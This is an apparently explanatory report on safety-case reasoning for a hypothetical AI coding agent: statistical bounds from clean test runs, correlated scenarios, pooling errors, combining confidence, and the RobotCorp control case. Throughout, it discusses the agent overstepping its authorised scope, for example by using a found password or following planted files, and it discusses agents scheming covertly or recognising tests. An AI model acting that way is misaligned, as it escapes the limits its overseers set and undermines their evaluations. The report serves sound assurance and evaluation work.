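Several pieces of evidence can also support the same claim. For instance, to show that the agent respects unstated limits, the company might use its own check, an outside firm's check and the logs of a supervised pilot. The argument is then a set of separate inferences, $E_1 \rightarrow C$, $E_2 \rightarrow C$ and so on, where the arrow means "makes more likely". *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* calls this an "alternative argument", since some confidence remains even if one piece of evidence proves worthless.

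The independence of the checks justifies the step from them to the claim. Herd and colleagues count two sources as independent if their underlying information does not overlap. They reduce uncertainty as independent sources accumulate, but average dependent ones. Overlap is easy to miss. Barrett and colleagues found it in the part of their robotics company's case that came from Google DeepMind, where claims about two different abilities rested on the same test method.

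The effect of one failed check depends on how it failed. If the outside firm's logs turn out to be corrupt, the company loses that line of evidence and keeps the rest. If the firm's check finds violations, the company has evidence against its claim, and clean results from the other two checks do not cancel it.

A courtroom example in *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015) shows how the choice of logical form matters. A prosecutor has a murder weapon linked to the suspect, an eyewitness and DNA. Each supports guilt separately, but if the prosecutor argues that the three together imply guilt, the defence only has to defeat the weakest. The company would be more tempted to make the opposite mistake and report that four of its five checks agree, as if they were five witnesses to the same event. But the four clean checks always stated the limit, so they don't show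 what the agent does when no limit is stated.

### No worse than an accepted baseline

In a comparison, the company argues that

$$r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{baseline}} \le \delta$$

where $r$ is a rate of violations and $\delta$ is a margin that the company sets in advance. The warrant is that the baseline is acceptably safe and that both systems faced the same tasks under the same conditions. If the agent does worse than the margin allows on one measure, the conclusion fails for that measure. Better results elsewhere don't make up for it unless the company decided beforehand how to trade one against the other.

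Lee and colleagues apply this pattern to government tenders, where two people normally score each bid. In a trial, GPT-4o replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic tenders, two human reviewers gave inconsistent scores 3.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 2.8 percent for a human and the model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the AI review process can be safely adopted.

That conclusion seems too strong. If the percentages count tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. The trial's acceptance threshold was 5 percent inconsistency, so a model noticeably worse than a human reviewer could have passed. Two reviewers can also agree on a wrong score, which the trial could not detect because no correct scores existed.

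The baseline may also be bad. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often don't define how safe the comparator is. Even a sound baseline can mislead when volumes change. Suppose human engineers handle 100 tickets with unstated limits a week and overstep on 3 percent of them, while the agent handles 1,000 and oversteps on 2 percent. The agent's rate is lower, but violations rise from 3 a week to 20.

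### The coding agent's case, step by step

The company chooses the every-facet argument because the company's claim covers the whole mix of tickets. To build it, the company can follow Assurance 2.0, the stricter version of Claims Arguments Evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby propose. In an ordinary safety case, subclaims often make the claim above them plausible without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step from subclaims to claim to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim must be true. The company adds whatever else a step needs as an extra subclaim, called a side-claim, with its own evidence. If the company cannot yet support a side-claim, it leaves the gap visible in the draft.

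One of their examples is close to what the company needs. A test process is sound if the procedure and the method of judging results are both sound, and the tested software is the actual software. The side-claim is that nothing else could make the process unsound.

The company starts from its top claim, that Release 1.0 leaves its authorised scope in at most 1 task in 1,000 under the listed conditions. It writes one subclaim for each facet, all with the same tolerated rate. It then adds two side-claims, that the facets are complete and that the tested and deployed systems match. The figures and other details in the table are invented.

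| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 violation in 1,000 tasks when the ticket states the limit | 0 violations in 300 runs | Real tickets are less tidy than the test tickets |
| The same when the limit is unstated | 6 violations in 300 runs | The result contradicts the subclaim |
| The same when overstepping would finish the task | 0 violations in 300 runs | The agent may have given up before it reached the obstacle |
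| The same when a file urges overstepping | 0 violations in 300 runs | One person wrote all the planted texts |
| The same over hours of work | 0 violations in 40 runs | 40 runs are too few |
| These facets cover every kind of ticket in the claim | A sorted sample of last year's tickets, still to be collected | Facets can combine, and no check combines an unstated limit with an obstacle |
| The tested system is the deployed system | A record of the model, system prompt, tools and permissions in both | The test repository contains no live credentials |

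The weighted average given earlier justifies the step from these seven subclaims to the top claim. If the list includes every kind of ticket and every rate is low enough, the overall rate is also low enough.

The steps from test runs to subclaims need a different warrant: that the scenarios resemble real tickets, the runs reached the limit under test, and the grader catches violations. No number of runs makes this kind of step deductive. Assurance 2.0 therefore asks whether the evidence is weighty enough to accept the subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a measure by the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim:

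$$\frac{t-f}{t+f}$$

Here $t$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $f$ is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A value near 0 means the evidence barely helps distinguish a true claim from a false one, and a negative value means it counts against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high" over exact numbers.

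The measure shows when evidence is weaker than it looks. If the agent usually gave up before it found the password in the blocked-path scenarios, an agent willing to use the password would have produced the same 300 clean runs, so their weight would be close to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion about a method of judging results that engineers had validated only on the previous version of the software, before the requirements changed.

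The table contains two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between evidence and claim, as when 40 runs are too few. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the 6 violations. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests handling rebutting defeaters with negated subclaims. For the coding agent, the diagram would include a box stating that the agent *does* exceed the tolerated rate when the limit is unstated, and the company would have to answer it.

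Bloomfield and Rushby go further and recommend a countercase, a whole safety case for the opposite of the top claim. For the coding agent, a critic could argue that it violates its scope on 2 percent of tickets with unstated limits, and that more than 1 in 20 real tickets leave the limit unstated, so the overall violation rate is above 1 in 1,000. The company has no evidence against the claim about how often limits are unstated, so it urgently needs the sample of last year's tickets.

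Some doubts will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, provided the company knows about them, has examined them and made a conscious decision about each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a category for doubts about circumstances outside the developer's control. For the coding agent, one such doubt is that engineers may write vaguer tickets once they have an assistant that rarely flags unclear ones.

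### What the 6 violations break

The company should check whether all 6 violations came from one badly written scenario. If they didn't, the subclaim about unstated limits is false, and an argument that needs every subclaim to be true no longer supports the top claim.

Pooling the five checks would not support the claim either. The agent committed 6 violations in 1,240 runs, or about 1 in 207, which is still nearly five times the tolerated rate. The pooled rate would also be a poor estimate of the rate in real use, because the company chose how many runs each check had, and the mix of real tickets will be different.

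The company has three honest ways to repair the argument.

The company could **narrow the claim** and say only that the agent stays in scope on tickets that name a folder. A new subclaim, that no other tickets reach the agent, would then replace the failed one. A ticket system that blocks the agent from being assigned tickets with a blank folder field would be good evidence for this, but an email asking engineers to fill in the field would be poor evidence. This repair is quick, but the agent does less of the work, and a ticket that names a folder may still leave out other limits, such as whether the agent may use a credential it finds. Barrett and colleagues tell reviewers to ask whether a case is coherent only because someone narrowed the system boundary. That would be true of this case, which is acceptable only if the boundary holds in daily use.

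The company could **change the agent and retest it**, by instructing it to ask before it changes anything the ticket doesn't mention. That makes it a new agent, so the company has to run all five checks again. If it repeated only the failed one, the other subclaims would rest on evidence about Release 1.0. The new instruction could also change other behaviour, for example by making the agent stop so early that it never meets an obstacle. The unstated-limits check needs new scenarios too, since the company designed the fix around the old ones. This is the slowest of the three repairs, but the only one that improves the agent's behaviour.

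The company could add a **permission barrier** that blocks every write outside the ticket's folder and gives the agent no write access until someone names a folder. If the agent tries to overstep on 2 percent of tickets with unstated limits, a barrier that stops 95 percent of those attempts brings the rate down to 1 in 1,000, even if every ticket left its limits unstated. Testers can try thousands of forbidden writes against the barrier in an afternoon, and the results don't depend on how the agent tends to behave.

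However, the barrier does not make the original claim true, because a blocked attempt is still a violation under the company's definition. The company would instead have to claim that out-of-scope actions *take effect* in at most 1 task in 1,000. Even then, a barrier against writing would not cover reading or sending data.

For a first release, the company should combine the barrier with the narrower claim, because it can test both mechanisms directly. It should then work on the agent, since an agent that keeps trying to overstep will eventually meet a misconfigured barrier. Whichever repair it chooses, it should keep the broken argument on file. Barrett and colleagues do this with a warrant they withdrew because no measurement could have shown it to be wrong.

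### Which types of claim, argument and evidence suit behavioural checks

Lee and colleagues, mostly at Australia's science agency CSIRO, sorted the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases into reusable types. The types overlap by design, so one argument may belong to several. The table's sorting by fit is a judgement about behavioural checks, not part of their framework.

| Part | Suits behavioural checks | Mostly needs other support |
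|---|---|---|
| Claims | *Constrained* (safe within stated conditions); *marginal* (at least as safe as a comparator) | *Absolute* (acceptably safe for a purpose); *capability-limited* (unable to do certain things) |
| Arguments | *Threshold-based* (estimated risk is below a set limit); *comparative*; *root-cause* (explains a failure and shows that a fix removed it) | *Layered* and *barrier*; *control* (restrictions stop the system); *intrinsic* (the model's own properties stop it); *dependability* (reliable, fault-tolerant design); *guideline-based* (the system follows a recognised framework) |
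| Evidence | Empirical tests; comparative benchmarks | Risk models; expert judgement; formal verification; operating data; studies of the model's internal mechanisms |

The coding agent's top claim is constrained, and the argument is threshold-based because the claim includes a number. The split into facets most resembles a layered argument, in which every layer has to meet its own criteria, although Lee and colleagues mean layers such as data, model and governance. The framework has no argument type for converging lines of evidence.

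Intrinsic arguments are the easiest to misuse. In one example from Lee and colleagues, safety training makes a model refuse forbidden requests across the tested scenarios. A behavioural check can support a claim about how often the model refuses, but it cannot establish that the model is unable to comply.

The permission barrier draws on the right-hand column. Formal verification could prove that the access rules never permit a write outside the folder, and operating data could later show whether anyone had switched them off. A root-cause argument would suit the retrained agent if the company could explain why the 6 violations happened. Lee and colleagues also found that at most a tenth of the studies they reviewed connect claims to monitoring and governance after release.

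### The RobotCorp case

Barrett and colleagues have published a much larger structure of this kind for RobotCorp, their fictional robotics company, whose coding agent would be based on Gemini 2.5. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code.

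The case uses seven main kinds of node. Claims, evidence and defeaters work as they do in the coding agent's case. Arguments connect claims either by decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, or by substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. Warrants state what a step depends on. A concretion fixes the meaning of a vague term, such as "unacceptable harm". A delegation moves a claim to a separate safety case, as RobotCorp does for human misuse and the agent's honest mistakes.

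Each split in the claims also splits the allowance for harm. Harm with human malice and harm without it each have an allowance of 1 in 20,000. The allowance for harm without malice is split again, into 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, which here means covertly pursuing a goal that the company does not share. The allowances add up only if every scenario belongs to exactly one branch, and the case includes a warrant that this is true. The next split does not add up yet, because the whole 1 in 40,000 for scheming is assigned to the claim about harm through product code, which leaves nothing for harm the agent might cause through the company's other systems.

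One branch under product code shows how the nodes fit together. Its claim is that all code entering the codebase traces back to an approved requirement or change ticket, and that a gate mechanically blocks code that does not. The planned evidence is a test of the gate on prepared examples, which would measure how much code it covers, how often it wrongly lets code through and how quickly it blocks a change. The defeater is that the requirement may be wrong or incomplete, so harmful code could still match its ticket. Barrett and colleagues rely on the process for writing requirements and on physical limits on the robots to address that danger. The same defeater applies to the invented coding agent, because its tickets define its scope and may also be wrong or incomplete.

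The evidence for the gate is marked "to be gathered", like nearly all the evidence for RobotCorp's new controls. Barrett and colleagues state that they are not arguing that the agent is safe to deploy at the moment. They began with a deployment decision, could not make the case for it, and changed the question to whether RobotCorp should pay for more work on controls and evidence. They intend the case to show that an argument for deployment would be possible if that work succeeded. One of its open defeaters is that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target in the top claim or assessed how much confidence it deserves.

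## How much confidence the combined results give

Four of the company's five checks found no violations, but an agent can pass a check without a violation and still commit them more often than the claim allows. An agent that commits one in every 500 tasks on average, twice the tolerated rate, has a better than even chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. The company therefore has to work out which violation rates its results rule out, and then how sure it can be of several subclaims at once. All the figures for the company in this section are invented or calculated from invented ones.

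### What a clean check rules out

Suppose the agent leaves its scope on a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean check would have been less than 1 in 20. For large $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$.

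| Clean, independent runs | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 40 (the long-tasks check) | 7.2% |
| 300 (each of the other three clean checks) | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

None of the clean checks comes close to supporting the claim. A check of 300 runs cannot rule out rates up to ten times the tolerated one, and the long-tasks check cannot rule out rates up to about 72 times it. The company could have worked this out before the first run, because 300 runs per check could not have established a rate of 1 in 1,000 even if the agent had behaved perfectly.

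The probability that the true rate lies below the bound depends on what one believed before the test as well as on the results, so it can differ from the 95 percent. Someone who starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely needs 4,602 clean tests to be 99 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 (Littlewood and Wright, 2007, *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*). The formula above, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, gives 4,603. The two answers nearly match because that starting belief favours no particular rate. A reviewer who already expects coding agents to stray would want more runs.

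Both calculations also assume that the test cases resemble real use, which Littlewood and Wright admit is unrealistic. If the test tickets are tidier than the ones engineers write, more runs cannot correct for the difference.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The four larger checks each have 300 runs but only 30 scenarios. If the agent has handled one ticket properly nine times, a tenth clean run is likely, because the files, the wording and the temptation are the same. Yet the clean-run formula gives the tenth run as much weight as a run on a new ticket.

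Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview ten people in each of 30 villages. They correct for it with a correlation, $\rho$, between members of a group. If $\rho$ is 0, two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios. If it is 1, every run of a scenario gives the same result. With $m$ runs per scenario, $n$ runs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

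independent runs. The company can put this number into the clean-run formula to get an approximate bound.

| Assumed correlation | 300 runs count as about | Upper bound after no violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

More repeats would help very little. As $m$ grows, a scenario's contribution levels off at $1/\rho$ independent runs. With a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 2, so the 30 scenarios together could never count for more than 60 independent runs, and the bound could never fall below 4.9 percent. If the company had instead run 300 different scenarios once each, it would have had the full 300 independent runs. Running the agent again is quicker than writing a good scenario, so test suites tend to have too many repeats.

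The company can't estimate the correlation from a clean check, because the estimate depends on whether violations cluster in the same scenarios, and a clean check has none. The check with 6 violations gives only a hint, because 6 violations are very little data and the correlation may differ between checks. The usual estimate (from an analysis of variance) would be about 0.56 if all 6 came from one scenario and about 0 if they came from 6 different scenarios.

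Before testing, the company should choose a correlation between runs of the same scenario, state that it is an assumption, and show how the bound changes if the correlation is higher. The most cautious choice is 1, which counts each scenario once, however many times it was run.

### Pooling the checks

Across all five checks the agent committed 6 violations in 1,240 runs, or 0.48 percent. When there are violations, the upper bound is the rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a 5 percent chance. For the check with unstated limits, the company solves

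$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{300}{k}p^k(1-p)^{300-k}=0.05$$

and gets about 3.9 percent, treating the runs as independent. The same calculation on the pooled runs gives just under 1 percent.

Someone who saw only the pooled figures would therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the agent strays on fewer than 1 task in 100. But it strayed on 2 in 100 tickets with unstated limits. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because even the lower bound for that check is about 0.9 percent, nearly nine times the tolerated rate.

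Tickets left the limit unstated in 300 of the 1,240 runs, so the pooled rate is right only for a mix in which 24 percent of tickets do so. The company could also lower the pooled rate without changing the agent, because another 1,000 runs with stated limits and no failures would bring it down to 0.27 percent.

Pooling would be valid if the company drew its test tickets at random from real work. Then 2,995 clean, independent runs would bound the overall violation rate at 1 in 1,000, without dividing tickets by facet. But a random sample would contain few tickets of any rare kind, so the company could have a sound estimate of the average and still know almost nothing about a rare kind of ticket on which a violation would be disastrous.

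Using the upper bound also means that the company's sample of last year's tickets must show a smaller share with unstated limits. If the agent violates limits on 3.9 percent of such tickets, the top claim could hold only if they make up at most about 1 ticket in 39, instead of 1 in 20, and even that assumes no violations on other tickets. If the runs are clustered with a correlation of 0.5, the upper bound rises to between 8 and 9 percent, and the share would have to be smaller still.

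### From a rate to a number of violations

If the agent's use grows to 20,000 tasks a month, an agent that only just meets the claim would commit about 20 violations a month. A violation rate of 1 percent, which 300 clean independent runs do not rule out, would produce 200. A rate of 5.3 percent, the bound after allowing for repeated scenarios, would produce 1,060.

These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts, and the agent may do much better. But a manager who hears "no violations in 300 runs" is likely to picture a number near zero, and the company has no evidence that rules out 200 stray edits a month. Converting the rate to a monthly count also makes the consequences easier to consider. Twenty stray edits a month might be a nuisance for the engineers who revert them, while reverting 200 could be a full-time job for one person.

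At this volume the agent would complete 2,995 real tasks in less than five days. If someone graded them all, the company would soon learn far more than it could from its checks, but only by letting the violations happen.

### Confidence in all the subclaims at once

Suppose the company repairs the agent, enlarges its checks, and becomes 95 percent confident in each of the five facet subclaims. The top claim needs all five to be true. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the five separate doubts, so joint confidence is at least

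$$1-5\times0.05=0.75$$

If the five subclaims are independent and each has 95 percent confidence, the confidence that all of them hold is $0.95^5$, or about 77 percent. It stays at 95 percent only if the subclaims are always all true or all false together. The case also depends on two side-claims, that the list of facets is complete and that the tested system is the deployed one. If each of those also has 95 percent confidence, the guaranteed minimum for all seven claims, however they depend on one another, falls to 65 percent.

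The company can be at least 95 percent confident in all five facet subclaims together, however they depend on one another, if it reaches 99 percent confidence in each. That takes 4,603 clean, independent runs per facet, or 23,015 in all, and the company has 1,240.

The company's argument is based on Assurance 2.0, a method whose original version had two rules for combining confidence in subclaims, adding the doubts and multiplying the confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both give very low numbers for large cases and take little account of how the argument works. The new method has a different rule for each relationship between subclaims. In one example, the three subclaims have confidences of 90, 85 and 80 percent.

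| Relationship between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using confidence in each step given the earlier ones | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part | Average | 85% |
| All support the same claim and overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
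| All support the same claim, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Depending on the rule, the combined confidence ranges from little better than 50 percent to near certainty. The coding agent's argument needs every subclaim to be true, so 75 to 77 percent is a better figure than the 95 percent the company would get by averaging five subclaims at 95 percent. The average might appeal to the company because its facets cover separate parts of the claim, but a weighted average of that kind gives only the chance that the subclaim covering a randomly chosen ticket is true.

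### Likelihood ratios and shared flaws

The outside firm's check, which the company might add to its own, would support a subclaim that already has some evidence. To see how much a second check adds, it helps to use the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not }C)}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence $E$ if the claim $C$ is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 74 percent chance of 300 clean runs, and one with a rate of 1 in 100 has a 5 percent chance. The clean result is therefore about 15 times as likely from the first agent as from the second, but only 3.3 times as likely as from an agent with a rate of 1 in 200. A clean check can therefore be good evidence that the failure rate isn't very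 high while giving little evidence that it is low enough.

If two checks were independent, their ratios would multiply, so two ratios of 15 would give 225. If the checks share a flaw, the ratios can't simply be multiplied. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the test scenarios are so artificial that any agent behaves well in them. If the scenarios are realistic, a bad agent has a 5 percent chance of passing a check. For simplicity, assume a good agent always passes.

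A bad agent then passes one check with probability $0.2+0.8\times0.05=0.24$, so the ratio is about 4.2. If a second check has the same flaw whenever the first does, a bad agent passes both with probability $0.2+0.8\times0.05^2=0.202$, and the ratio rises only to about 5. If each check instead had an independent 20 percent chance of a flaw, a bad agent would pass both with probability $0.24^2$, and the ratio would be about 17.

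If the company starts from even odds, one clean check makes it 81 percent confident that the agent is good. A second clean check with the same flaw raises this to 83 percent, while one with a separate flaw raises it to 95 percent. The likelihood ratio from checks that share the flaw can't exceed $1/0.2=5$, so a hundred of them give less confidence than two with separate flaws. Checks would share a flaw if the grader missed the same kind of edit in all of them, or if the agent recognised when it was being tested.

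*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the general rule for a second piece of evidence:

$$\frac{P(C\mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C\mid E_1)}=\frac{P(E_2\mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2\mid E_1)}$$

A second result adds the most confidence when the claim would make it likely but the first result alone would not. In the example, after one clean check, a second check with the same flaw had a 97 percent chance of being clean, so a clean result would add little confidence. A second check with a separate flaw had an 85 percent chance, so a clean result would add more. The company should therefore pay the outside firm to write its own tickets and build its own grader, even if that means fewer runs.

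The final probability can be high even when the tests contributed little. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, software that passes its tests has a 99.5 percent chance of being correct. But faulty software would also pass about a third of the time, because the method of judging the results is weak. Most of the confidence came from the starting assumptions, which already made the software about 98.5 percent likely to be correct. Bloomfield and Rushby say the figures are made up, but a company that trusts its own agent could easily credit its tests with confidence that came from its assumptions.

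### Two arguments for the same claim

Engineers of safety-critical software call an argument "multi-legged" if it combines several lines of evidence for the same conclusion. An old British defence standard suggested basing one leg on logical proof and another on statistical testing.

Littlewood and Wright studied how much the second leg adds. They modelled a safety system that should fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, the system passes a long series of tests, and an "oracle" judges whether each result is correct. In the verification leg, engineers prove that the system matches its specification. Both the oracle and the specification may be wrong, and because the oracle probably comes from the specification, an error in one makes an error in the other more likely. Littlewood and Wright represented these dependencies in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked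 probabilities, and derived general formulas from it rather than only calculating with particular numbers.

In one plausible example, each leg alone left 12 percent doubt about the claim, and combining them reduced it to 4.5 percent. If the company multiplied the two doubts as though they were independent, it would get 1.4 percent, about a third of the correct figure. In another example, where the doubts about the specification and the oracle were more closely linked, adding verification to testing reduced the doubt only from 7.4 to 6.2 percent.

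Adding a second leg of evidence can even reduce confidence. In one case Littlewood and Wright found, an expert starts out 80 percent confident in the claim. A successful proof alone raises this to 96.6 percent, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96 percent. Both together raise it to only 96.7 percent, well below the figure for the tests alone.

This happens because the expert already thought a perfect system very unlikely. In the model, an imperfect system almost never passes verification against a correct specification, but any system passes against an incorrect one. A successful proof therefore makes the expert suspect the specification. Adding the proof to the tests raises the expert's doubt about it from 0.04 to 3.7 percent. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, and the clean tests are much weaker evidence.

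Tests without failures can lower confidence in the same way. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence from 99.6 to 66.8 percent. They raised the expert's doubt about the oracle from 0.6 to about 47 percent, and doubt about the specification from 0.4 to about 33 percent. Similarly, if thousands of runs on very tempting tickets produced no violations, the coding agent's reviewers could reasonably begin to wonder whether the grader was working.

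Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs in these examples, and their model makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about wrong specifications and oracles. So the examples show that extra favourable evidence *can* lower confidence, but not how often it does. The more common danger is probably that the company will count two legs as independent when they rest on the same assumption.

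If nobody can justify the independence of two legs, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the cautious option of using the confidence of the stronger leg and giving no credit for the other. The company should do that with the outside firm's check until it has compared the two sets of tickets and graders.

### Very low failure rates

The number of test runs needed grows in proportion to how rare the failure must be. Bounding a failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about ten times as many runs without a failure as bounding it at 1 in 1,000. For the most critical systems, it soon becomes impossible to run enough tests.

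Some safety-critical systems must have fewer than $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. By the clean-run formula, establishing that rate at 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Such requirements prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). In the 1993 paper, they warned that these requirements often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

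*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reaches the same conclusion about ordinary software and fault-tolerant software, in which several separately written versions do the same job. If the versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their modest failure rates to get a tiny one for the whole system. But no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

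Industrial standards have not fully resolved the problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at the standard's most demanding level, although another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

An AI safety case can run into this limit quickly. RobotCorp's target is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. Establishing that from trials alone would take almost 30,000 harmless three-month trials, or about 7,500 years of operation. So whatever its checks find, RobotCorp has to rely mostly on controls and reasoning.

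The coding agent's claim is less ambitious. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest", and 1 in 1,000 is modest by these standards. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who never try it may miss chances to reduce risk. Testers can also run a thousand copies of an agent at once, which they can't do with a power station. With 100 copies, 2,995 tasks of four hours each would take about five days. Writing that many realistic tasks and grading them properly would be much harder.

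### A single number for the whole case

Bounds on test results cover only the countable part of a safety case. Some researchers also want to give a probability that the top claim is true, including the parts that rest on judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that certainty about such claims is rarely possible, so expert judgement will still be needed. Researchers disagree about whether to express that judgement as a number.

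Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples of the problems with stating confidence in words and in numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

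*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried the older version of Assurance 2.0 on part of an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. Three subclaims supported it: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would update the safety case within five more, and the developer would shut the system down within one day of that. The researchers assigned illustrative probabilities to the evidence, such as 60 percent for detection and 80 percent for shutdown, and to each side-claim.

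Multiplying the confidence in each of the seven components gave an overall confidence of 20 percent, and adding up the doubts about them gave an overall confidence of zero. Reaching 95 percent by either method would have required about 99.3 percent confidence in each component. These seven components were a small fragment of a much larger case, so the components of a full case would have to be more certain still.

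The researchers suspected that the methods were partly responsible for the low confidence. Every new subclaim with any uncertainty lowers the total, so a more thorough case can score worse than a careless one. That objection is sound in general, but it doesn't explain this fragment's low score. When Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the fragment with their new method, they found that each step depends on the success of the earlier ones, and that multiplying was correct. Their answer was about 22 percent, so the three uncertain steps are unlikely to all hold.

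Estimating the probabilities is harder. For judgements about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system, the 2025 study tried a version of the Delphi method. In the usual form, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The researchers replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered in rounds until their estimates were close together, for at most five rounds. In the final figure, the researchers gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

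The researchers tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had been settled after the model's training data ended. The model's forecasts were better calibrated than those of the site's users, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to how often events happened. The researchers then applied the method to eight defeaters of the cyber argument. The estimated probability that a doubt was justified was between 62 and 73 percent for seven of them, and 19 percent for the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning.

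Repeated trials gave similar answers, and the researchers value this reproducibility. But the 50 "experts" are copies of one model, which makes them an extreme case of checks with a shared flaw. If the model is wrong about how AI companies behave, all 50 will probably make the same mistake, and their agreement will make it look reliable. Calibration on 100 general questions is also weak evidence of skill at judging safety arguments. A forecaster who gave every event its average frequency would be well calibrated without knowing anything about any particular case. The method may be useful for finding doubts to investigate, but the company should not use the resulting percentages in a release decision.

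Many practitioners distrust quantitative methods. The same study cites interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed such methods negatively and one positively. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of these methods for NASA and showed that all of them could produce implausible results. In one of their examples, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, two subclaims with confidences of 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent, even though the evidence has not changed.

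Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived because ten small tests would each deserve less confidence than one large one. They also calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound, and a subclaim as weak as the one about unstated limits would fail at that stage. This answers the objection if reviewers check the logic properly, but a manager who sees only "90.9 percent" cannot tell whether they did.

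Confidence figures are more useful for deciding what to work on next. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation that combines the risk if the argument is right with the risk if it is wrong:

$$R = P_{\text{ok}}R_{\text{ok}} + (1-P_{\text{ok}})R_{\text{not ok}}$$

Suppose the company is 77 percent confident in its argument. If the argument is right, the agent commits a violation on 0.1 percent of tasks, and if it is wrong, on 2 percent. The expected rate is then about 0.54 percent, or 107 violations in 20,000 monthly tasks. Halving the 0.1 percent rate would prevent only about 8 of them. Raising confidence in the argument to 95 percent would reduce the total to about 39, provided the new evidence supported the argument. The exact figures depend on guesses, but the comparison holds for a wide range of them, so the company has good reason to investigate its doubts about the argument before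 improving the agent's performance on tickets it already handles well.

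## Judging the quality of each check

All the bounds so far assume that in each of 300 clean runs the agent could have left its scope but did not, and that the grader would have detected it if it had. The company should question these assumptions first, because a broken scenario or an unreliable grader can invalidate an otherwise correct calculation.

| What must hold | Reviewer's question | Remedy |
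|---|---|---|
| The scenario works as intended | Has someone finished it by the permitted route, and do the engineers agree on where the limit lies? | Repair the scenario and rerun it |
| The agent could have committed a violation | In how many runs did it reach the limit? | Start runs at the limit, and count only those that reach it |
| The grader is accurate | What share of known violations does it catch? | Plant violations, measure the share and widen the bound |
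| The tested configuration matches the released one | Which settings differ, and how could each affect the rate? | Rerun the checks on the release build |
| The records are complete and traceable | Can the company account for every run it started? | Number runs at launch and keep every transcript |
| The agent treats the test like real work | Would it have done the same on a real ticket? | More realistic scenarios, and evidence of other kinds |

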